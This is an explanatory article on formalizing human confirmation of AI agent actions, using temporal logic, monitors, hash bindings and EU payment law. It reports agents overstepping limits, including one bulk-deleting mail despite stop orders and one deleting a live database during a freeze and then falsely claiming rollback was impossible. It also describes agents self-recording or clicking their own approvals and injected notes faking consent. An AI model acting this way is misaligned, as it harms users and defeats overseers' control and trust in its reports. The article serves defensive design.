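# Formalizing human confirmation of language-model agent actions

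## What "confirm before acting" says about an agent's trace

Human confirmation is a safeguard that requires a person to approve an AI agent's action before the software around the agent carries it out. An agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, so the action may be anything from a bank transfer to a file deletion. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) lists approval at the moment of action as one of the three common ways of deciding what an agent may do, along with automatic review by a model and rules that the user writes in advance. People often state the safeguard in a short phrase such as "confirm before acting". Formalizing it means turning that phrase into a condition on the recorded events of an agent's run, exact enough for a program to decide whether the run met it.

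A case from February 2026 shows why the words "confirm before acting" are not enough. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, reproduced by Willison (2026), ended "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent's software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited input. The instruction was lost in the process, and the agent began to trash old mail in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent it one question and three orders to stop, but the commands kept running. She ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand. Afterwards the agent wrote "I violated it. You're right to be upset", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI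 Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Yue called her part a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

Yan cites the incident and concludes that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's instruction was part of the model's input, along with the e-mails and the output of earlier commands, and it could influence the next command only while it remained there. As far as her posts show, no separate program checked whether she had approved the model's commands before they reached the mailbox.

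*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a similar loss. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform had credentials for a live database. On the ninth day of the project, it ran a destructive command even though the project's owner had repeatedly ordered a code freeze. The command deleted records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent then falsely reported that a rollback was impossible. The slides attribute the loss to the freeze being only a written instruction, which the model could ignore, and add that the agent's own account was the only record of the day. Enforcing a rule regardless of what the model writes therefore requires a record that the model does not write and a program that checks that record.

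### Traces, monitors and four operators

A tool call is one request by the agent to run a named tool with given arguments. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through these calls. This makes the calls the natural place to check. The trace is the time-stamped, ordered record of events in the agent's run. It includes the calls and whatever else the surrounding software logs, such as a person's click on an approval button, but not the model's internal reasoning.

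Suppose a firm owes supplier S17 480 euros. The firm's agent prepares the payment, and Ana, who keeps the accounts, has to confirm it. Write a for the action pay(S17, 480), meaning the tool with its full arguments. Four kinds of event matter:

- request(k, a): the agent asks for approval of action a, and the system gives the request an identifier k.
- confirm(u, k, a): person u approves action a under identifier k.
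- act(k, a): the system executes action a under confirmation k.
- cancel(k): from here on confirmation k no longer counts, for instance because Ana withdrew it.

A trace property is a condition that each trace satisfies or violates on its own, such as "no payment precedes its confirmation." If every request starts a new run, "Ana refuses at least one request in fifty over the year" is not a trace property, because checking it requires more than one trace. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and blocks or reports violations.

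Temporal logic extends the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" and "if … then" (→) with a few operators that describe order in time. In the table below, φ and ψ stand for any conditions, and i is the position in the trace at which the monitor evaluates them.

| Symbol | Name | When it is true at position i |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ holds at every position of the trace |
| O φ | once | φ holds at position i or at some earlier one |
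| Y φ | previous | there is a position i − 1, and φ holds there |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ holds at i or at some earlier position, and φ holds at every position after that one, up to and including i |

The supplier payment, done properly, gives a trace of three events. The right-hand columns show the value of three formulas at each event. Without arguments, confirm and cancel mean "some confirmation" and "some cancellation" at that position.

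| Time | Event | O confirm | Y confirm | ¬cancel S confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | request(k1, a) | false | false | false |
| 10:05 | confirm(ana, k1, a) | true | false | true |
| 10:06 | act(k1, a) | true | true | true |

The value of Y at the first event is a matter of convention. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) treats the first event as its own predecessor, because a monitor may start in the middle of a run. It mentions "false" as the alternative, which is more cautious for payments because an empty record contains no approval.

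The same paper explains why such formulas take little time and memory to check. O φ is true now if φ is true now or if O φ was true one event ago. φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one event ago. The monitor therefore never has to reread the trace, and however long the run lasts, it keeps two bits for each part of the formula, one for the current event and one for the previous event. That bound applies to formulas without arguments. If a formula includes identifiers, payees or amounts, the monitor also has to store the values that may still affect the result.

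### The naive rule

The most direct translation of "confirm before acting" is

G(act → O confirm)

The formula means that at every point in the trace where the system executes an action, a person has given a confirmation at that point or earlier. The three-event trace satisfies it. If Yue had approved nothing beforehand, OpenClaw's run on her inbox violates it at the first deletion, and a monitor with this formula would have stopped the agent there. But if she had approved the deletion of a single message in the test inbox earlier in the same trace, the same monitor would have allowed the whole bulk deletion.

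This follows from the recursion for O, which makes O confirm true at the first confirmation and at every later event. The naive rule therefore forbids actions before the first confirmation and allows every action after it. Each of the following traces satisfies the rule.

| What happened | Trace |
|---|---|
| Ana confirmed another payment | confirm(ana, k1, pay(S17, 480)), then act(k2, pay(S22, 9000)) |
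| Ana confirmed last month | 3 November: confirm(ana, k1, a); 4 December: act(k1, a) |
| Ana confirmed once, for ten payments | confirm(ana, k1, a), then act(k1, a) ten times |
| Ana withdrew her approval | confirm(ana, k1, a), cancel(k1), then act(k1, a) |

In one trace, supplier S22 receives 9,000 euros under an approval to pay someone else 480 euros. In another, the approval is a month old and may concern an invoice that the firm has since settled by other means. In a third, ten executions send S17 a total of 4,800 euros. The trace with the withdrawal records the cancellation, but the formula has no term for it, so O confirm is still true at the payment. The formula ¬cancel S confirm, which requires a confirmation with no cancellation since, would be false there. Adding the action's arguments to the formula would catch the payment to S22 but not the problems in the other three traces.

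Rules of this form are in use, at least in research. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives five of them, for deletions, payments and other risky actions, and checks recorded agent runs against them with an existing monitor, MonPoly. The formula for deletions is "always, for every a, if a is destructive, then once approved a." In one worked example, the agent searches a database, reads, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and deletes. The conversion to a trace keeps each action's class and the run number but drops the arguments. The monitor therefore receives an approval followed by a destructive action, both in run 395, and raises no alarm. Because the arguments are missing, an approval for one record would clear the deletion of any other.

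On most of the recorded runs, the opposite happened. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and in 6 of 483 from STAC, a collection of multi-step attacks. Where no confirmation ever occurs, O confirm is false throughout and the naive rule amounts to "never act". On AgentDojo, the five rules therefore fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and also on 29.3% of the harmless runs, the same verdicts that a list of risky keywords would have given. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message at the start, so the user never gets a turn to approve anything. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the user's consent before changing records, 1,039 of 1,980 runs contain words of permission before the change. The naive rule thus forbids everything until somebody confirms something,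 and then permits everything.

### What a confirmation has to settle

Each failure corresponds to a fact about the confirmation that the formula omits. There are seven such facts, and the four traces above show only some of them.

- Who confirmed? The bare term confirm has no person in it, so an event that the agent's own code wrote into the log would satisfy the rule as well as Ana's click.
- Which action did she approve? For a payment the answer includes at least the payee and the amount.
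- Which effect? If someone changes the bank account on file for S17 after Ana's approval, the call pay(S17, 480) is still the same text, and the money goes elsewhere.
- How long does the approval last?
- How often may the agent use it? Ana had one invoice in front of her.
- Until what change does it hold? A withdrawal is the plain case, and a corrected invoice might be another.
- With how much attention did she give it? A click after half a second leaves the same event in the trace as a click after reading the invoice, and attention tends to decline as requests pile up (approval fatigue).

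Engineers have arrived at much of this list without temporal logic. The approval record in the UT Austin slides contains a fingerprint of the exact proposed action, the authenticated approver, the time of issue, an expiry time fifteen minutes later and a single-use number. Kekatos and colleagues also propose that an approval should apply to one exact payee and amount instead of a class of actions, but they could not test the idea because the benchmarks lack the necessary fields. Neither design includes a field to record whether the approver was paying attention.

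### Why a monitor can enforce such rules

The naive rule has gaps, but its form suits enforcement because it is a safety property. This means that every trace that violates the rule has a finite prefix that no continuation can make satisfy it. If a run opens with act(k1, a), for example, O confirm is false at that event, and it remains false there even if Ana confirms the payment a minute later.

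*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a mechanism which monitors a program's steps, and halts the program when it is about to break a policy, can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism can judge a run only by its steps so far, not by other runs that might have occurred. It has no information about future steps, so it cannot let a bad beginning pass on the chance that the run will later satisfy the policy. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. The policy "no user waits longer than a minute" meets these conditions, but "no user waits for ever" does not, since any unfinished run might still serve the user. The converse of the result is false, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by any mechanism of this kind. Access rules that depend on a run's history are a standard example of enforceable policies, as Basin et al. (2012) note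 in restating the result, and a confirmation rule is one of these.

The contrast matters for agents because many natural requirements concern later events. For example, no unfinished trace can violate "Every confirmed payment eventually goes out", because the payment may still go out. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, postpones rules of this type until the run has ended. A confirmation rule depends only on what happened before the action, so a monitor can decide it when the agent proposes to act. This remains true when the formula also covers the approver, the arguments, the age of the approval, earlier uses and cancellations, provided all of these are in the trace by then.

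A monitor can block an action without ending the run. Schneider considers replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one "not materially different" from halting, so a monitor may block one payment, return an error message and let the agent go on to the next invoice. Xiao and colleagues apply this approach to tool calls. Their monitor rejects a call at the first point where the trace permanently violates a rule, and one of their examples is a refund policy that requires prior approval. Elkoussy and Perez provisionally add each proposed call to the trace, evaluate the rules and execute the call only if it breaks none of them. In one of their test settings, the system blocks a violating call with a warning but allows the identical call if the agent repeats it. This setting was meant to improve compliance and did so in five of seven models, but if it were used to guard payments, it would let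 the agent make an unconfirmed payment by repeating the call.

Enforcement also depends on where the monitor is placed. Yan describes a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that receives every call and applies the rules before forwarding it. The proxy keeps its own state, so compacting the model's input cannot erase a rule. But it can only block calls that pass through it. OpenClaw trashed Yue's mail with shell commands, which a monitor attached to a dedicated mail tool would not have detected.

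Temporal logic is the most common formal basis for work of this kind. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They found temporal logic in 13 (34%), theorem proving in 4, and methods based on graphs or automata in another 4. They also judge runtime monitoring to be the most mature form of enforcement. The count for temporal logic is rough, because when three of the reviewers screened the results of a repeated search, they put three of the 13 studies outside the review's scope and found eleven eligible studies that it had missed. Without those three, the share is 10 of 35, or about 29%. The past-time operators used above also appear in this literature. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that treats a conversation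 with a language model as a trace and checks past-time policies on it.

A well-formed formula can still fail to express what its author meant. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which language models translated English requirements into temporal logic with 44.4% accuracy unaided and 86.11% when a user helped resolve ambiguities. Translating "confirm before acting" as G(act → O confirm) is the same kind of mistake. A monitor can easily check the formula, but Ana would not recognize it as her instruction.

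## Who gave the confirmation and how it enters the trace

The naive rule accepts any event named confirm, regardless of what wrote it to the trace. If the agent's own code can write that event, a monitor can enforce the rule without error and still allow an action the user never confirmed.

A confirm event can enter the trace in three ways. The model may read a chat message and classify it as approval. A program may search the message for a pattern, such as the word "yes". Or a person may press a button or sign a request in software that records the answer directly and that the agent cannot write to. For Ana's payment to S17, all three can produce the same line, confirm(ana, k1, a) at 10:05, but only the last is hard for the agent to fake or misread.

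### A yes in a conversation

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Before the shop's agent changes the database, it must "list the action detail and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". The airline's policy contains almost the same sentence. This wording is more exact than "confirm before acting" because it specifies what the customer must see first and what the answer must be. For a cancelled order, the shop's policy requires the customer to confirm the order number and the reason.

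The policy does not define which messages count as a yes. Suppose the agent has proposed in one message to cancel an order and return a lamp from another.

| Customer's reply | Search for "yes" | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | confirmed | Whether it covers one change or both |
| "Yes, if the refund for the order goes to my gift card." | confirmed | Whether the condition holds (the shop refunds cancelled orders to the original payment method) |
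| "Yes, but how long does the refund take?" | confirmed | Whether she still agrees on hearing "5 to 7 business days" |
| "Go ahead with both." | nothing | Nothing, but the search misses it |

Yao and colleagues give a sample reply that such a search would wrongly count as confirmation. An agent has just updated a reservation and asks whether it can help with anything else, and the customer answers, "Yes, I also want to cancel another flight." The customer is accepting further help, and the agent has not yet proposed an action to approve. Kekatos and colleagues used a search of this general kind when they counted τ-bench runs with words of permission.

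The benchmark scores an agent only by comparing the final database with the expected one and checking that the agent gave the customer the required information. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that issues a return without asking for confirmation can therefore get full marks.

The measured rate of violations depends heavily on how the confirmation clause is read. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written policies into a gate that allows or blocks each tool call, and first tests an agent without the gate on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On a strict reading of the clause, 66.3% of the agent's database changes broke the policy. On a more permissive "batch" reading, in which one yes can presumably cover several changes, 36.8% did. The policy does not specify which reading is correct.

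The NOMOS gate takes its facts only from the customer's messages and the results of tools, never from the model's claims, so an agent cannot get past it by asserting that the customer agreed. On the strict reading, violations with the gate in place fell to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. But the gate does not call a language model while the agent works, so it has to recognize a yes by a fixed procedure, and replies like those in the table are hard for any fixed procedure to interpret.

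A second language model could read the conversation instead, since checking the call's arguments cannot establish that the customer agreed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) takes this approach. It classifies the airline policy's explicit yes as a requirement that depends on the dialogue, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) classifies the retail version the same way. A verifier that reads the dialogue can recognize "go ahead" as a yes and detect a condition attached to it, but it is slower. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented PolicyGuard, the average simulated conversation took 74% longer. The resulting confirm event is still one model's interpretation of what a customer meant, though at least it does not come from the model proposing the action.

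### When the agent records the approval

Agent-C, a framework that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a language for rules about the order of tool calls. Its main construct is before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂). Each call of tool P that meets condition φ₁ requires an earlier call of tool P′ that meets condition φ₂. In the notation used above, this is roughly

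G((P ∧ φ₁) → Y O (P′ ∧ φ₂))

where ∧ means "and", and Y makes the earlier call strictly earlier. The condition φ₂ may compare the arguments of both calls and may also refer to the earlier call's output. For example, before the agent reads an order, it must have looked up the customer by e-mail address, and the lookup must have returned the account that owns the order. The agent chooses the address to look up, but the database supplies the answer.

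The confirmation rule has no such outside support. Agent-C's trace contains tool calls, their outputs and the state of the tools, but not the customer's messages. To encode τ-bench's rule, Kamath and colleagues added a tool named action_confirmed. The agent itself calls this tool, which only records an approval in the trace. Their rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier action_confirmed call with the name of the cancellation tool and the same order number. It doesn't constrain the call's output or the reason for the cancellation, although the policy requires the customer to confirm the reason too.

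An agent that calls action_confirmed without asking anybody therefore satisfies the rule. Agent-C may even make such calls more likely. When it rejects a cancellation because the confirmation is missing, it has the model generate a compliant call instead, and action_confirmed is compliant whether or not the customer has answered.

Over ordinary and adversarial tasks together, Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised conformance, the share of finished traces that satisfy the encoded rules, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6%, respectively. The paper also proves that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant, so a correct implementation has to score 100%. This is a substantial result for rules about account ownership or refunds, where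 the database supplies the facts. For confirmation, a score of 100% means that an action_confirmed call came before each change, but it does not measure how often a customer had said yes.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, comes closer to a real answer. The agent calls a tool named human_in_the_loop with a question in its own words, such as whether it may create a new project, and a simulated user automatically confirms. If a person replaced the simulated user, the answer would come from outside the model, but the model would still write the question. For example, the agent might fill in 4,800 euros and ask Ana, "May I pay the S17 invoice?" Her yes would be a real answer, but the question would not have told her the amount.

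### Handing the decision to the user

AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), can interrupt an agent and ask a person to decide. A rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is user_inspection, which makes the agent ask the user whether to proceed before it transfers the money.

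Under the formal definition of user_inspection, if the user permits the action, the agent's trajectory stays unchanged and the action goes ahead. If the user stops it, the agent ends its task there. The user is asked just before the action, so the agent has no old approval to reuse. But the unchanged trajectory contains no confirm event. The definition records neither the user's name nor the time of the answer, so a later rule cannot refer to the approval, and an auditor could not find it without a separate log.

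In Wang and colleagues' test with code-writing agents, the authors acted as the user. They examined the programs that their rules had flagged and let 58 of 333 run, which they judged harmless. Kamath and colleagues later compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, but they set AgentSpec to reject violating calls. AgentSpec's average conformance of 82.27% with open-weight models therefore does not measure how well user_inspection works.

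### A record outside the agent's reach

The remaining option is for separate software to collect the approval and write the event. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for tool calls in a system where the agent never writes approval records. The customer confirms a proposal on a trusted screen, and the monitor accepts the confirmation only for that exact proposal. In the paper's example, an attacker plants a note in a tool's output to claim that the customer has already approved an exchange and to direct the price difference to the attacker's gift card. An agent misled by the note still cannot produce the confirmation, so the monitor denies the call and the agent has to ask the customer.

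LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, and 338 of them were changes that the customer had not confirmed. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that the monitor's decisions agree with the temporal logic of its policies. This guarantee assumes that the facts supplied to the monitor are true, including that the person at the trusted screen was the customer.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows that a browser agent working in the user's signed-in session can press the approval button itself, so a click does not prove that a person was there. If Ana's agent controls the browser in which she approves payments, confirm(ana, k1, a) may record the agent's own click. To rule this out, Ana has to approve somewhere the agent cannot operate, such as on her phone, or with something the agent lacks, such as a signing key. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) treats these as separate properties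 when it compares its own design with six others. Of the six, only AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, gets an unqualified yes for both.

AID-Guard, which Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) describe in *AID-Guard*, spells out the whole sequence:

1. The model proposes a description of the actions it wants to take. The description is unsigned and gives no permission to do anything.
2. A trusted review screen shows the user every field that carries authority. For Ana, these would include the payee, the amount and the account to debit.
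3. The user signs the approved description with a key registered beforehand.
4. A gateway, which is software outside the agent, registers the signed approval, and later permissions have to derive from it.
5. If the policy also requires the user to be present for a particular action, a confirmation service signs a second statement about that action in its exact context.

The agent may write anything in the first step, but it has no key for the third. Trusted services determine who is acting and under what authority without relying on the agent's account. The confirm event then represents a signature that anyone with the public key can check.

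This moves the trust to other components. Tong and colleagues list the review screen, the signing component and the registries of keys and roles among the parts that must not fail. If the screen showed Ana 480 euros while she signed for 4,800, the design would fail. An attacker who stole the confirmation key could fake the user's presence in the last step but could not forge the original approval.

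In one test where the attacker fully controlled the component that proposes actions, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and let through all 44 matching legitimate proposals. The approved descriptions in these trials came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so no person read a screen. The paper leaves user studies to future work. The strictest setting also reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, from 41 to 20 out of 48 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max.

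### Whether the person may approve the action

A genuine yes can come from the wrong person. In one of Agent-C's adversarial tests, a customer named Lucas Wilson asks the airline to cancel reservation Z7GOZK, which belongs to another customer, Olivia Gonzalez. An agent under DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a language model judges compliance, cancelled it at once. Wilson is scripted to confirm if the agent reads out the details, so listing them and waiting for an explicit yes would not have prevented the wrongful cancellation.

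The rule therefore needs a condition on the approver. Write entitled(u, a) for "person u may approve action a". With ∃ for "there is", the rule becomes

G(act → O ∃u, k, a (confirm(u, k, a) ∧ entitled(u, a)))

The formula now requires a confirmation before every execution, from someone who was allowed to give it. It still does not connect the confirmed action with the executed one.

The firm has to specify who is entitled to approve which actions. It might allow Ana to approve invoices from registered suppliers up to 1,000 euros and require the finance director's approval for anything larger. Ana would then be entitled to approve pay(S17, 480) but not pay(S22, 9000). This table of permissions needs the same protection as the approval record, because an agent that could edit it could make anyone an approver. The agent's own account should not appear in the table.

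In customer service, entitlement mostly means ownership. Kamath and colleagues require the order's owner to match the customer the agent looked up, and LeanGuard has a similar check. Of the calls Sankar and colleagues report as stopped on τ²-bench, 268 concerned something the customer did not own. Such checks depend on knowing who the customer is. τ-bench's shop identifies people by e-mail address or by name and postcode, which a relative or former flatmate may well know, so the u in confirm(u, k, a) is only a claimed identity.

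The position of entitled in the formula also matters. Inside O, the monitor evaluates it at the moment of the confirmation. If Ana approves the payment at 10:05 and loses her authority at 10:06, a payment at 10:07 still satisfies the rule. The alternative is

G(act → ∃u, k, a (entitled(u, a) ∧ O confirm(u, k, a)))

which evaluates her authority at the payment. This version stops the 10:07 payment, but it would accept an approval from a trainee who gained the authority only afterwards. The first version is the better starting point, because a person without authority should not be able to create a valid confirmation. A firm can then treat the later loss of authority as an event that cancels the confirmation.

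### Subagents and later sessions

Suppose Ana approves the payment and her agent then passes the job to a subagent, a second agent that it starts for part of the work. Or suppose the session ends before the payment and a new one continues the task. The event confirm(ana, k1, a) includes neither an agent nor a session, so the formula does not determine whether her approval carries over.

Whether an approval carries over to other sessions then depends on how the software happens to keep its log. If each session has its own trace, O confirm is false at the start of every new one and the approval is lost. If all sessions and subagents write to a shared trace, an approval given in one counts in all of them. LeanGuard makes the choice explicit by allowing its past-time operators to consider only the events of one conversation, resource or principal (the person or account concerned). A rule limited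 to the conversation ignores approvals from earlier conversations even if the log still holds them.

Carrying the approval over to a subagent saves Ana from answering a second request with no new information, since S17 receives the same 480 euros whichever agent sends the call. But the risk grows with the breadth of the approval. A subagent has little room to misuse an approval for one exact payment that can happen only once. If Ana approved "this month's supplier invoices", though, a subagent that has read a forged invoice could use her approval for a payment she never considered.

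AID-Guard treats subagents as no more trustworthy than the main agent. It ties each transaction to the current session and issues each permission to a particular holder, who must prove that they have a key. In a separate test, Tong and colleagues blocked attacks that included replaying a permission in another session. The user's signed approval is separate from these permissions and can support more of them up to its limit, but each call needs a new permission. *Approval Laundering* (2026) similarly describes an approval credential with separate checks for identity, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. These checks can detect when one agent has passed an approval to another, which a single confirmation dialog does not do by itself.

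For the payment to S17, the software that issues k1 can store the requesting agent and session with k1 and refuse it from any other agent or session. If the firm wants subagents to carry out approved payments, the review screen should list that permission among the fields Ana signs. Otherwise her agent could extend her approval to other agents by delegating the work.

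## Tying a confirmation to one exact call and its arguments

The rule now requires an approval from someone entitled to give it, but Ana's approval of one payment still permits any other. It lacks a binding, the link that makes a confirmation valid for one particular action and no other. In the formula, the binding takes one variable:

G ∀a (act(a) → O confirm(a))

Here ∀a means "for every action a", act(a) is short for "the system executes a under some confirmation", and confirm(a) is short for "a person entitled to approve a confirms it". Because ∀a applies to the whole condition, both halves must concern the same action. The earlier formula had a separate "there is an a" inside O, so confirming any action satisfied it.

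Suppose Ana confirms 480 euros and the agent then sends 4,800, perhaps through a misplaced decimal point.

| Time | Event | O confirm | O confirm(pay(S17, 480)) | O confirm(pay(S17, 4800)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | request(k1, pay(S17, 480)) | false | false | false |
| 10:05 | confirm(ana, k1, pay(S17, 480)) | true | true | false |
| 10:06 | act(k1, pay(S17, 4800)) | true | true | false |

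At 10:06, the naive rule requires only O confirm, which is true, so the payment goes out. The new rule takes a from the executed call, so it requires the last column to be true. It is false, so the monitor blocks the payment. The new rule also catches the 9,000-euro payment to S22 in the first set of bad traces. It does not catch the month-old approval, the ten executions or the withdrawn approval, because in each case the agent executes exactly what Ana confirmed.

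### From a call to a fingerprint

On paper, two actions are either equal or not. In software, a tool call usually arrives as JSON, a text format for structured data, and one payment has many possible spellings. The amount may come before the payee or after it, and the currency may be missing because the tool assumes euros. A common solution is to reduce each call to a fingerprint and compare the fingerprints:

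1. Check the arguments against the tool's definition and fill in every default, such as the currency and the account to debit.
2. Write the tool's name and the complete arguments in a canonical form, meaning one fixed spelling for each action.
3. Compute a hash of that text. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.
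4. Show Ana the action and store the hash with her confirmation.
5. When the call is about to run, repeat the first three steps on the arguments that will actually reach the tool.
6. Execute the call only if the two hashes are equal.

The tool's name has to be part of the text. Otherwise, an approval to schedule a payment of 480 euros to S17 would also authorize a call to a tool that sends the same amount immediately.

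*Approve What, Exactly?* uses a variant of this procedure. Its gateway builds a descriptor from the tool, the arguments and some context, such as the user and the session, and hashes it with SHA-256. The descriptor excludes the agent's own explanation of the call. The user's phone signs a challenge that depends on the hash, and the gateway then executes its stored copy of the call, so the agent cannot submit a second version. The gate in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) also requires every authorization that a call needs to refer to the same canonical action. Sankar and colleagues' LeanGuard monitor ties the customer's confirmation to both the proposal and a revision of the stored data, in case the data change after the approval.

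*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form that has no spaces between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name and allows only one way to write each number. The scheme does not remove other variation. The table shows what happens if the software hashes the canonical text without first filling in the defaults.

| Approved call and executed call | Hashes | Result |
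|---|---|---|
| Same fields in a different order | equal | correct |
| 480 and 480.0 | equal | correct |
| Currency left out, then given as "EUR" | different | refuses the approved payment |
| "Müller" with ü as one character, then as u plus an accent | different | refuses the approved payment |
| Two payees listed in a different order | different | refuses the approved payments |
| Account 9007199254740992, then 9007199254740993, both written as numbers | equal | pays into another account |

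Most of these failures make the system ask Ana to approve the same payment twice. The last one is worse because JCS treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). Two account numbers above that limit that differ only in the last digit can therefore end up as the same text. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing numbers this long as strings. They also forbid objects that contain the same field twice. If a call gave the amount first as 480 and then as 4,800, the review screen might use the first figure and the payment tool the second.

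An omitted default can cause either kind of error. JSON has no default values, so the canonical form cannot supply them. In the table, the omission makes the monitor refuse the right payment. But suppose the agent omits the debit account both when it asks for confirmation and when it pays, and an administrator changes the default from the main account to the payroll account in between. The two hashes match, so the money leaves the wrong account. If the software fills in the defaults before computing each hash, the two ways of writing the currency produce the same hash, and the two accounts produce different ones.

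Even an exact match of contents may be looser than the approver intended. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language whose core was verified with the proof checker Lean, offers a stricter test. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to e-mail a public summary of a private report once. The monitor rejects an edited summary under the old approval, as any hash comparison would. It also rejects a newly computed summary with identical text, because each tool result gets its own identity and the approval covers only the result that the reviewer approved. This would add little for Ana's payment, since 480 euros is the same sum whichever calculation produced it. The stricter test makes more sense for a long document that she only skimmed, because she may have approved it partly because of where it came from.

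### When the approver edits the request

Ana may want to correct a request instead of refusing it. Suppose the agent asks to pay 4,800 euros and she changes the amount to 480 before approving. The trace then contains request(k1, pay(S17, 4800)) followed by confirm(ana, k1, pay(S17, 480)). The formula compares the payment with the confirmation, so the software has to hash the edited call. If it kept the hash of the original request, it would allow the payment of 4,800 euros and block the payment of 480 that Ana approved.

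In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models and agents, an approver can answer a call with "modify" and must then supply the new call, according to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*. If the new call is missing, the decision counts as a rejection. The approver may change only the arguments, and if the new call is for another tool, neither tool runs and the test case ends with an error. The new arguments must be complete, including any defaults the software had filled in, or the call does not run. The call also does not run if an approver program alters it in place and then answers "approve".

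Inspect can be this strict because it standardizes the call before the approver sees it. For tools it runs itself, it checks the arguments, converts them to the types the tool requires and writes the result as JSON, including the defaults of structured arguments. The tool then runs on arguments rebuilt from the approved JSON. If the original arguments cannot be recovered from the JSON, for instance because it contains a secret only in masked form, the call fails. The log keeps the call the model proposed, the call as the approver saw it, the modified version and the arguments that ran, so an auditor can check the binding afterwards.

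The built-in human approver cannot edit calls, because an operator at the terminal has no way to enter a modified one. Edits have to come from a custom approver, which might be a program, a model or a firm's own review screen.

Agents that run their own tool loop and only send their model requests through Inspect are harder to check. Inspect gives such an agent the approved arguments but does not execute the call, so the log contains the approval but no execution. UK AISI warns that this approval records permission only. A monitor reading this log would find no act events, so the trace would satisfy G ∀a (act(a) → O confirm(a)) whatever the agent did. Inspect does enforce the match between execution and approval for tools it runs on the host for such an agent. By default, each of these tools runs only for a call the model proposed, only once per proposal, and only with the approved arguments.

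### The same rule in payment law

European law already contains a binding rule for payments. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) has the heading "Dynamic linking". It applies to electronic remote payments that need strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity with at least two elements, such as a password and a phone, and the process produces an authentication code. The Article has four main requirements:

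- The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- The code that the payment provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

A code for 480 euros to S17 therefore does not work for 4,800 euros or for S22. This is the formula above with *a* reduced to a payee and an amount. The Regulation does not prescribe a technique, but its preamble mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the payer's own device need not compute the code. The directive behind the Regulation is due for replacement. The Council of the EU adopted the successor texts on 29 October 2026, as Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks*.

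*Approve What, Exactly?* extends the idea of dynamic linking to every argument of a call. This matters because the amount and payee do not fully identify a payment. For example, the code need not depend on the account to debit. For a batch, the code need only be specific to the total and the specified payees. If Ana approves 480 euros for S17 and 9,000 for S22 as one batch, swapping the amounts would leave the total and payees unchanged, so the code alone would not reveal the swap. However, the Regulation separately requires providers to protect the integrity of the amount and payee throughout the authentication.

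### What agent frameworks bind

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and Wang, 2026) found that 32 of 41 popular open-source agent applications and developer kits had no approval step by default, and so no confirmation to tie to a call. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared how frameworks that do have an approval step connect the approval to the call.

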